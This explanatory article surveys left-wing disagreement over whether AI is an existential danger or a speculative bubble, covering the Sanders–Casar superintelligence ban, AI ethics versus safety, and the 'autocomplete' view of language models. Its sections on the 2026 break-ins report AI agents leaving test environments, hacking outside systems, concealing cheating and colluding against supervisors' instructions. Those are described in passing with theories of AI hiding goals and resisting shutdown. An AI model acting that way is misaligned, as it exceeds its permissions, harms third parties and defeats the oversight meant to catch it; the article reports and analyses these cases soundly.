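# Existential danger or speculative bubble: how the left disagrees about AI

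## What the dispute is about and how it arose

On the left, socialists, labour activists, progressive politicians and critical academics disagree about what kind of danger artificial intelligence (AI) poses. They all oppose the few companies that build the most advanced systems. The existential-risk camp believes that AI could escape human control and endanger humanity. The bubble camp believes that the companies greatly overstate what AI can do, and that the main danger is the investment boom based on those claims. Present-harms critics worry less about either danger than about the damage AI already does at work, in war, in welfare systems and to the environment.

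On 16 September 2026 the American socialist magazine Jacobin published *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, in which the British author Richard Seymour (2026) called the industry's warnings of extinction a way of selling its product. The next day it published *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, in which Leigh Phillips (2026) answered that the exaggeration and the danger are both real.

Most of the people involved are American or British. They include Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Others are writers for Jacobin, The Nation, Current Affairs, n+1 and the New Statesman, and academics such as the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. A few continental Europeans, such as the Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis and the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, write for the same readers. The wider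 American argument about AI does not follow party lines. In International Viewpoint's *Battle over AI Creates New Political Allies and Enemies* (2026), the socialist writer Dan La Botz lists Sanders, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and the heads of the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic among those who want to slow or regulate AI.

### The main terms

A large language model is the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Engineers first train it to predict the next piece of text in passages written by people. The model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and the training program compares these probabilities with the real continuation and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. To write, the model produces a likely next word, adds it to the text and predicts again from the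 longer text.

Developers then usually train the model further. In Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, Dan Kagan-Kans explains that this later training favours responses people prefer, and that newer "reasoning" models learn to work through problems step by step. An agent is a model that can also use tools, such as a web browser, and take many steps towards a goal. People on the left disagree about how much the later training changes. On the autocomplete view, language models still only string together probable words, so they don't understand anything or pose a threat.

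Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that would exceed human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Many who expect it think AI would get there by improving itself, with each version designing a better one faster than people could follow. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar, sets a lower threshold. According to its summary, the bill covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

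Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. People could survive the second kind of catastrophe. Some writers use the phrase more loosely. For example, the introduction to Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) lists extreme disruption of the labour market among AI's "existential risks". Such disruption would be grave, but it would not meet the narrower definition.

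The bubble camp borrows its central term from finance. In a speculative bubble, expectations of resale or growth keep pushing prices or investment beyond what the income from the assets can plausibly justify. Hype is a claim about a technology that goes beyond the evidence and serves to attract money, users or political favour. Hype can contribute to a bubble, but investors can also overpay for a technology that works as advertised.

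### Chronology

- 2021: Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published the paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", programs that piece words together statistically without knowing what they mean.
- 2021: Lee Vinsel, a scholar of science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and spreads a technology's exaggerated claims while condemning it.
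- March 2023: An open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months.
- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that begins, as quoted in Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".
- January 2024: Jacobin ran a cover story on AI and extinction by the journalist Garrison Lovely, who wrote in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI* that the left was giving up its chance to shape the technology.
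- February 2026: Commentators argued over Kagan-Kans's charge that the left was ignoring AI, with the technology writer Brian Merchant replying in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* and Catherine Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, warning that progressives could lose the political battle.
- July 2026: News broke that a swarm of OpenAI agents had left a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, after which Anthropic and Meta admitted that their own models had also escaped containment.
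- 3 September 2026: Sanders and Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, which made Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).
- Second week of September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned in public that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

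International Viewpoint puts the number of agents in the July incident at 700, while *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement of the bill from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, gives more than 1,000.

Coxon's resignation set off a burst of articles, and writers disagreed within magazines as well as between them. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation on 14 September, David Futrelle (2026) told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. The same magazine had earlier published the opinion, quoted by Transformer, that AI "knows" things only as a calculator knows that 2 plus 3 is 5.

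### AI ethics and AI safety, 2021–2023

The "stochastic parrots" paper and the statement on extinction came out of two research communities, AI ethics and AI safety, which had developed largely apart. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked how people could keep control of a machine more intelligent than themselves. Later researchers turned that worry into engineering problems, such as how to prevent reward hacking, in which a system collects its reward without doing the intended job, and how to supervise a system whose work people cannot easily check. The field owes much to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources and treat preventing human extinction as a moral priority.

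AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. Its researchers studied systems already in use and asked whom these systems treated unfairly, who was responsible for the mistakes and whether the people affected could find out how decisions were made. Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety can attribute the same failure to different causes. If a hiring program rejected qualified women, a safety researcher would suspect that the developers had given it the wrong objective. An ethics researcher would see a company automating its own past discrimination, and would ask whose interests the objective served.

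In 2023 the two communities began to compete openly for public attention. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* describes the fear of extinction as the loudest perspective in the debate and names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, often called godfathers of AI, among those who hold it. Hanna and Bender objected in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography were the real threats, and that companies were steering regulators towards imaginary ones.

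Roytburg and Miller use the term "distraction argument" for the claim that talk of existential risk draws money, talent and policy away from people whom AI is already hurting. They also record a complaint from the engineering side that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too general to build into a model. Some critics challenged the philosophy behind AI safety as well as its priorities. Gebru and Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a cluster of ideas that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* notes that they meant the term as a criticism.

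Safety and ethics researchers mostly write papers with others in their own community. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and mapped the collaborations between their authors. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one community, and 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the two. The study sorted papers largely by their vocabulary, so it is much better evidence of who works together and on what than of what they believe. It also found more overlap than the 83% figure suggests, since about half of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) go further in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural* and treat the picture of two opposed camps as a caricature.

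The left mostly adopted the ethics side of this quarrel. Hanna and Bender were writing about wage theft, policing and the people who label data for low pay, all familiar left-wing subjects, whereas company executives had signed the extinction warnings. Transformer describes the autocomplete view in left-wing magazines as a popular version of what critical academics had already argued, with Bender as its main source. In his cover story, Lovely tried to bring the other side's concerns to socialist readers, and he found the debate between the two sides "vitriolic".

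### Four questions in one quarrel

People on all sides tend to argue about four questions at once: how capable AI is and will become, whether it could escape human control, whether the investment in it will pay off, and who should decide about its development. The letter of March 2023 combines three of them. In a passage that Bernie Sanders's Senate office (2026) copied into a draft bill on data centres, it moves within a few lines from machines that might "outsmart" people, to losing control of civilisation, to the power of "unelected tech leaders". A New Statesman column (2026) from the bubble camp similarly moves from a "hype machine" that governments and journalists believe to the prediction that the bubble will burst, as though showing that claims about AI's abilities are false also showed that it is a bad investment.

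The questions require different evidence. Tests and records of completed work show what AI can do now, and forecasts of its future ability must extrapolate from them. A system's ability does not determine whether people can control it, because a very capable system might reliably do as its operators ask, while a weaker one might escape badly built restraints. The July incident is therefore direct evidence of how well companies contain their present systems, but only indirect evidence of whether superintelligence is near. Whether investors recover their money depends on prices, costs and competitors as well as product quality.

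Measurement cannot settle who should make decisions about AI. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can still object to private companies making those decisions for everyone. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argues that this objection holds "whether or not" AI brings about human extinction. The existential-risk camp and many of its critics agree on this point. When Sanders announced his bill, he said that a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" must not hold the future of humanity in their hands.

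### Powerful, overpriced, or both

Whether AI is a world-changing technology and whether it is a bubble are separate questions, so there are four possible positions. Much of the public argument assumes that AI must be one or the other.

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology critic, doubts both the technology and the investment. Transformer quotes him calling AI "just a word guessing program", and an interviewer for Salon (2026) summed up his remedy as popping the bubble and salvaging what people can.

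Sanders takes the opposite view of the technology. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a Senate speech of 25 February, Sanders (2026) said the country was at the start of "the most profound technological revolution in world history". He is less explicit about the investment. In June he proposed a public wealth fund paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Such a tax makes most sense as the basis of a lasting fund if the stock keeps its value, so the plan suggests, but does not prove, that he expects the companies to prosper.

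Varoufakis (2026), in *Can we escape AI slavery?*, argues that AI is both a bubble about to burst and a technology about to prove the doubters wrong. He expects the business of selling chatbot subscriptions to fail, because costs are rising faster than revenue and because the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a rival could offer a comparable service free. He expects a second business to survive the crash, in which companies such as Amazon use AI to learn each customer's habits, make themselves hard to leave and charge for access to everything sold through them.

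| | The investment is sound | The investment is a bubble |
|---|---|---|
| **AI becomes very powerful** | Bernie Sanders (by inference from his stock-tax plan) | Yanis Varoufakis |
| **AI does not become very powerful** | No prominent figure on the left | Cory Doctorow |

The empty cell is a coherent position because software can repay its investors without being able to rule the world, as accounting software can. The top row also covers different kinds of power. Varoufakis fears what companies will do to people with AI. Sanders shares that fear and also fears what AI might do without anyone's permission.

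A powerful technology can be a bad investment. Suppose a company borrows $100 billion to build data centres, and its model can then do most office work. If three rivals offer a model just as good, competition may push the price down to little more than the cost of running it. The company would then be unable to repay its loan, even though offices everywhere had changed. Kagan-Kans similarly calls a crash entirely possible in Transformer, but doubts that it would stop AI development. Bregman also belongs in the top row, because he complains in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* that "AI denial" has become a problem of the left, but his belief in the technology does not commit him to thinking that AI companies are worth their share prices.

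A person can also belong in the bottom row without calling AI useless. Merchant, who rejects the idea that AI will exterminate humanity, told the Carnegie Endowment that he would "definitely not go so far" as to deny its usefulness, and gave writing code as an example.

Present-harms critics do not fit the table because the harms that concern them do not depend on either answer. Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), accepts that rogue agents and superintelligence deserve attention but finds the debate about them largely beside the point. He cites a CNN report that an American military analyst used a chatbot to describe the cargo of a Chinese ship. The chatbot's description falsely included parts for a nuclear weapons programme. People trusted it, and military aircraft had taken off for an operation to board the ship before officials discovered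 the error.

Hanna and Bender share Marcetic's priorities, though their book *The AI Con* (2025), which calls AI "a bill of goods", also puts them close to Doctorow. Merchant's *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (2026) denies that AI will kill everyone, but argues that the fear of it may help build a movement against what the technology companies are already doing.

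## The left-wing case that AI endangers humanity

Garrison Lovely and Bernie Sanders have set out the left-wing case most fully. Lovely made it in his Jacobin cover story, *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, and Sanders has made it in speeches, newspaper articles and a bill. Neither of them states the argument formally, but it amounts to this:

1. Companies are building AI systems that may come to exceed human ability.
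2. Nobody can reliably control such systems.
3. Competition for profit, and between states, stops any company from slowing down alone.
4. Therefore only public power can prevent disaster.

Most AI safety researchers would agree that superhuman systems may be coming and that nobody knows how to control them. Lovely and Sanders add an economic explanation of why the companies continue anyway, and a conclusion about who should decide. They also assume, without saying so, that a powerful system outside human control would do something disastrous. Several left-wing critics object to that assumption.

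### Profit and competition

Lovely's explanation starts with wages. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, would need no pay, breaks or union. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, a summary of his essay published in Obsolete, he imagines a future model that can do most of a worker's tasks for a few dollars a day. Each copy would earn far more than it cost, so its owner would run more copies. Lovely thinks there could be billions of these digital workers.

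Lovely uses the same reasoning to answer people who say that someone could simply unplug a dangerous system. A model powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be "the most valuable thing in existence", and he thinks it might be easier to unplug the New York Stock Exchange. AI safety researchers often worry that a machine would resist shutdown, but Lovely also worries that the corporation that owns it would refuse to use a working off switch.

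Executives' public statements fit this account. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from Sanders's office, quotes several. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, strongly supported an attempt at slowing development, provided that other countries did the same. People caught in a race would say this, since each might prefer a general halt but lose by halting alone. An executive who didn't want to stop might also say it, because nobody expects the condition to be met.

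The companies' record is consistent with their executives being either trapped or insincere. Bernie Sanders's Senate office lists promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or delay development if their models outran their safeguards, and complains that none has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise. A law that bound every company would deal with the problem in either case.

Profit is only part of the explanation. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, yet it built nuclear and biological weapons, and an anthrax leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people in 1979. A socialist government with armed rivals might also build dangerous AI. Donald Trump cites rivalry with China as a reason to develop AI quickly. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

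Companies have less reason for caution than governments. A government must weigh growth and military advantage against stability and its own popularity, while a company can leave other people to bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. Competition therefore goes a long way to explain why no company stops alone, but public ownership would not by itself end the race between states. Sanders seems to accept this, because he opposes racing "with China or anyone else" and wants treaties as well as domestic law.

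### Three meanings of "existential"

People on the left use the word "existential" for extinction and for a permanent loss of control, either to machines or to the machines' owners. Some also use it for the loss of a whole class's livelihood, such as that of office workers or truck drivers.

In *Extinction-level capitalism*, the lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick mainly fears control by the owners of AI. He calls literal extinction "esoteric" and expects AI to wear down democracy gradually, even if it works exactly as its makers intend. He argues that ordinary people have political influence partly because the economy needs them, so if AI lets wealth collect in fewer hands, everyone else will lose first economic and then political importance. He borrows an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner. After a mechanical tomato harvester reached California, the number of growers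 fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, because only the richer farms could afford the machine.

As the harvester shows, a machine can concentrate an industry even if nobody designed it to. The change may not be permanent, since governments have broken up concentrated wealth before. Those who think it would be permanent argue that workers whom nobody needs cannot gain anything by striking.

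Sanders writes about all of these outcomes, sometimes within a few paragraphs. His main texts are the February speech in the Congressional Record (2026) and two newspaper articles, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* in the Wall Street Journal and *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now* in the Guardian.

| Text | Sanders's words | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | "an existential risk to the human race", followed by Geoffrey Hinton's warning that AI could "wipe out humanity" | Extinction |
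| Guardian | "an existential threat to human control of the planet" | Loss of control to machines |
| Senate speech | "an existential threat to the human race", and then, "in other words", people could "lose control over the planet" | Extinction and loss of control, treated as the same thing |
| Guardian | powerful men could "shape the future of humanity without any democratic input" | Loss of control to owners; he does not call it existential |
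| Senate speech | "how will people survive if they have no income?" | Loss of livelihood; he does not call it existential |

In these texts Sanders uses the word "existential" only for what machines might do, although he spends more time on jobs and billionaires. His only real confusion is equating extinction with losing control, in the Senate speech. Butterick mentions a comparison by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that shows the difference: gorillas still exist, but people now decide what happens to them.

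Sanders is also more tentative than his opponents sometimes suggest. He told the Senate that "some very knowledgeable people fear" a loss of control, and the subheading of the Wall Street Journal article says that AI kills jobs, equality, connection, democracy "and maybe the human race". He admits that he failed physics in college, and he relies on what experts such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio tell him. Lovely also relies on experts, citing a 2022 survey in which nearly half of machine-learning researchers saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI could lead to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Such surveys show that many specialists share the fear, but the percentages are opinions, since there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency.

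Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez jointly proposed a moratorium on new data centres, though they fear different outcomes. According to The Independent, Sanders said the fear of AI "running the world" was no longer so outrageous. Ocasio-Cortez warned of "a massive economic bubble" that could threaten the economy as the 2008 crisis did.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

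Sanders and Greg Casar introduced their bill on 23 September 2026, and it is now S. 5493 in the Senate. It has five main parts:

- A permanent ban on building or deploying superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the text defines this as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
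- An immediate pause on advanced AI, meaning any system whose training takes 10^25 or more calculations. The pause would end once a new department had a full staff and clear rules.
- A cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would need a charter from it to build or sell advanced AI, would submit their plans before starting work and would need its approval before releasing a system to the public.
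- Penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.
- A duty on the department to work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere.

The sponsors appear to have narrowed the main definition in September. The summary that Sanders and Casar first released also covered systems that "match" human performance, but the introduced text, as Stan describes it, requires a system to outperform humans.

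The pause applies much more widely than the ban. In his February speech Sanders said that training the most advanced models would soon take an octillion (10^27) calculations. The bill's threshold is a hundredth of that, so the pause would stop work on the leading companies' next models, whether or not they were close to superintelligence. Casar spoke hopefully to reporters about medical breakthroughs and said that the bill would not pause all AI, which is accurate because work on smaller systems could continue.

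Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, as saying that an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the present path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

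Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said banning advances in AI would be "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that shares the sponsors' fear of superintelligence, praised them for acting but asked for "a more measured approach". Common Dreams contrasts the proposal with a milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which a federal agency would publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents. Casar argues against voluntary schemes by saying that no other industry sets its rules according to its own tolerance for risk.

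The argument from competition also creates a difficulty for the bill's sponsors. If no company can safely stop alone, perhaps no country can either, and the bill would pause American development before any treaty existed. Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry had raised this point. The sponsors could reply that a national pause would at least end the race among American companies, and that there would be some time to negotiate because the United States leads China "by a lot", as Trump himself says. Sanders points to the Cold War, when Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. But Reagan did not disarm before he negotiated, so the comparison supports the hope of an agreement more than it supports pausing first.

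The bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse if it does not pass before that Congress ends in early January 2027. In November Casar was already discussing a "skinny bill" for the next Congress. It would deal only with recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI.

### Does the ban cover AI already in use?

On 19 November 2026 Del Schlangen argued in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the bill would outlaw systems that people already use. He objected to a part of the text that received less attention than the definition of superintelligence. The bill lists six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include deceiving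 people, helping to design weapons of mass destruction and getting round restrictions to hack into computers.

Schlangen then cited the sponsors' press release, which says current models can hack into computers in this way and "can automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, the leading companies' current models already meet two of the six tests. He added that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

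Casar, one of the sponsors, said in September that companies had already built models too powerful to control properly and that Congress should ban such systems immediately, so he may well intend the bill to cover existing models. According to the summary, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company could alter a model and keep it. Removing a tendency to resist shutdown might be feasible, but removing the ability to speed up AI research would be much harder, because that ability draws on the same programming skill that customers pay for.

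Schlangen's reading of the text is convincing. Supporters who think today's models are dangerous can accept the consequence, but they should then describe the bill as a ban on today's most advanced AI as well as on a hypothetical future kind.

### How close superhuman systems are

The dispute about the word "automate" also bears on how soon AI might exceed human ability. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research organisation GovAI, explains how automating AI research might speed up progress. Only a few thousand people now work on the most advanced systems. If AI could do their jobs, companies could run the equivalent of millions of researchers in parallel. These would build better AI researchers, and years of progress might then take months.

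GovAI gives two pieces of evidence that this has begun. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI was completing 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely finished research tasks that would take its staff days. Later that month, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned governments about such an intelligence explosion.

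The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that Anthropic's figures imply this. He argues that handing a task to AI is several steps away from automating the whole research process, and further still from faster progress or an intelligence explosion. He notes that many programming teams now let AI write nearly all their code, but they release software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users remains unclear. People still do the work between the tasks, such as deciding what is worth doing, and this work is hard to specify. Narayanan expects this human bottleneck to remain, and he values it because it gives people many chances to check what the machines are doing.

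Newer evidence counts partly against Narayanan. Schlangen cites a November estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research and development. But METR measured well-specified tasks, which Narayanan expects AI to take over, so its estimate doesn't rule out the bottleneck he describes.

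The left-wing argument requires only that superhuman systems *may* arrive, which would be hard to rule out with acceleration of this size. Narayanan does not dismiss the possibility either. He thinks a closed loop in which AI improves itself without people could upset the balance of control, and that it would be a more useful target for regulators than superintelligence or a set number of calculations. His position is closer to Casar's "skinny bill" than to the act Casar introduced with Sanders.

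### Can a model have goals of its own?

In Jacobin, Richard Seymour attacks the idea that an AI system could turn against people. He traces the theory to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and sets it out roughly as follows. A system can become very capable without sharing its designers' aims, and in training it may pick up an aim that nobody intended. Whatever the aim, the system is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, prevents changes to the aim and gathers resources. It therefore has a reason to hide the aim until it can act on it.

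Seymour replies that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat. The model is a fixed mathematical function that produces an output whenever somebody runs it, and it has no inner life and no continuing existence between uses. Researchers speak of its "goals" because doing so helps them predict its behaviour, a habit philosophers call the intentional stance. In Seymour's view, such a goal is only a regularity that engineers observe in the output, and it cannot cause anything. He argues that Bostrom turns this regularity into an inner force that can generate further goals, such as self-preservation.

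This warning about language is fair, but it removes less of the danger than Seymour supposes. A chess program beats nearly everyone who plays it without wanting to win, because training has adjusted it to find winning moves. Similarly, if training has produced an AI agent that reliably gets round obstacles, the people who set up those obstacles have a problem, whether or not philosophers would say the agent wants anything.

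Seymour's point about continuity is also weaker for agents than for chatbots. Software around the model runs it repeatedly and feeds earlier results back in, so one task can continue for days even though each run is separate.

His objection to the last part of the theory is more serious. A system could pursue its assigned tasks very persistently without ever developing a general drive to survive or gain power. People who predict such a drive need evidence for it.

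### The break-ins of 2026

The incidents of 2026 are evidence of how stubbornly models pursue tasks. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in a safety exercise, and Axios reports they were looking for answers to their assignment. They tried to hide their cheating and cooperation, and acknowledged in messages to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. Sanders's office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

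In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four occasions on which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

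Similar failures at four leading companies within one year are strong evidence that developers can't yet contain their systems reliably. Human error contributed, at least at Anthropic, but a reliable method of control would not fail whenever somebody misconfigures a test. The OpenAI case is more worrying than Anthropic's because concealment undermines the supervision meant to catch mistakes. Both cases partly undercut Seymour's argument, since the agents did serious, unauthorised things and caused damage whether or not they had real goals.

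In the accounts of both companies' incidents, however, the models used forbidden means to pursue ordinary assignments that people had given them. Sanders's office quotes alarming messages from the OpenAI agents, including "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." That message fits badly with the prediction that such systems will try above all to preserve themselves, but it is weak evidence against that prediction because a model's messages may be a poor guide to what causes its behaviour.

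### From lost control to extinction

Nathan Robinson, the editor of Current Affairs, asks how exactly a computer program would end humanity. The break-ins do not show how this would happen. To cause extinction, a system would need to do something humans could not survive, keep doing it while people tried to stop it, and have the physical means to reach everyone.

Believers in the risk explain why an AI system might endanger humanity better than they explain how. Lovely says they do not expect a machine to turn evil, and quotes Stephen Hawking's comparison with a hydroelectric engineer who floods an anthill without any malice towards the ants. People might similarly die because they were in the way of a system's project. Seymour's summary of the theory mentions a system that takes over biological laboratories or military equipment, or obtains money and hires people to do its work.

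Sanders's office says that AI has recently helped to create new viruses, and that the same ability could lead to biological weapons that kill tens of millions of people. That would be among the worst disasters in history, but more than 99% of humanity would survive it. It also wouldn't require a loss of control over AI, because a person could cause it using an obedient one.

A common reply to Robinson's question is that a weak chess player can be sure of losing to a champion without predicting the moves. This reply has some force against anyone who demands an exact plan, but chess players know from experience that champions win, and both sides have the same pieces. A superintelligence would start without factories or an army, and nobody knows how far intelligence alone could make up for that. There is much stronger evidence that companies are losing control of some systems than that such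 a loss would kill everyone. Sanders can still defend regulation on the first claim alone, as he did at the bill's launch when he compared the possible damage to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a global pandemic.

### Faulty AI that people trust too much

Branko Marcetic argues in Jacobin that AI already carries "profound danger for the human race" because people are putting unreliable technology into nearly every part of life and believing what it produces. This danger does not depend on AI becoming more intelligent than people. His main example is the chatbot's false report about a Chinese ship's cargo. He argues that the mistake could have led to fighting between the United States and China, and a war between two nuclear powers could threaten the survival of the species.

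CNN's reporting supports the central facts. Lillis and Cohen (2026) write in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report circulated across the American military in the spring, during the war with Iran, and that the military made plans to act in response. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which summarises CNN's story, adds that an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest. The claim that AI "almost started a war" is less well supported, because it is the judgement of one of CNN's sources and officials called off the boarding. Even if American forces had boarded the ship, China might not have fought back, and a clash at sea might not have become a nuclear war.

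Marcetic's extinction scenario also depends on several uncertain steps, but each is familiar. Governments have misread intelligence and started wars before, and nuclear weapons exist, whereas nobody has yet built a superintelligence or seen how one would behave.

Citing Bloomberg, he writes in his other military example that American officers used Maven, an AI tool from Palantir, to cut the work of choosing targets in Iran from hours to a few minutes. The officers assumed the tool would catch any errors in the intelligence, but it did not, and an American attack killed scores of schoolgirls.

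Lovely had described this fear in 2024 as the worry that people would give "biased, brittle, and confabulating systems" too much responsibility. He attributed it to AI ethics researchers and contrasted it with the fear of extinction. The two fears are compatible, since an army could trust a faulty chatbot this year and lose control of a much better system later. But they require different rules. A ban on superintelligence would not have kept the chatbot away from the analyst, and a pause on training new models would have left existing ones in use. Marcetic's examples support limits on what officials may do with AI's answers, starting with a requirement that somebody check the evidence before aircraft take off.

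## Whether language models are only autocomplete

Marcetic fears that people trust AI too much. Much of the bubble camp argues that AI deserves little trust because it is only autocomplete. This view starts from an accurate description of how models produce text.

### Predicting the next word

Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "She poured the tea into the". It gives a probability to every token it could add next. Tokens can be whole words or pieces of words, but this example uses whole words for simplicity. The figures here are invented, but a real model produces the same kind of list.

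| Next word | Probability | Penalty if the real text has this word |
|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| mug | 0.22 | 1.51 |
| saucer | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| sink | 0.03 | 3.51 |
| all others together | 0.11 | depends on the word |

In the first stage of training, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the real next word, so a less probable word brings a larger penalty. If the passage went on with "sink", the training program would change the model's internal numbers to make "sink" slightly more probable in that setting. When the finished model writes, software picks a word from the list, and would choose "cup" about 60 times in 100.

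If another sentence is added in front, "The tea had gone cold and she no longer wanted it," a good predictor should move most of its probability to "sink". No programmer writes a rule about cold tea, so training has to produce, somewhere in the model's internal numbers, a process that takes account of what people do with drinks they don't want. "Autocomplete" describes the task of prediction but very little of what it takes to do the task well.

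In reinforcement learning, which comes later, engineers give the model a mathematics problem with a known answer and have it write, say, 100 attempts. If eight reach the right answer, the training program makes the steps in those eight more probable and the steps in the others less probable. For programming problems, engineers test whether the code runs and does its job. For ordinary conversation, they often use a second model, trained on people's ratings, to score the replies.

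After enough of this training, a word's probability reflects both how often people write it in that context and how often it has led to a reply that scored well. The model still produces one token at a time, so "next-word predictor" still describes its output, but the phrase leaves out what the later training selected for.

### The argument from form to failure

The autocomplete view has four steps:

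1. Language models learn only from the form of text, meaning which words occur near which others.
2. Meaning requires a link between words and something outside language.
3. Therefore language models cannot understand what they read or write.
4. Therefore they cannot do the things that their makers promise or that others fear.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the academic version of the first three steps in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two people on separate desert islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and then cuts in and impersonates one of the islanders. It can manage small talk. But when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick"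 with real bears and sticks.

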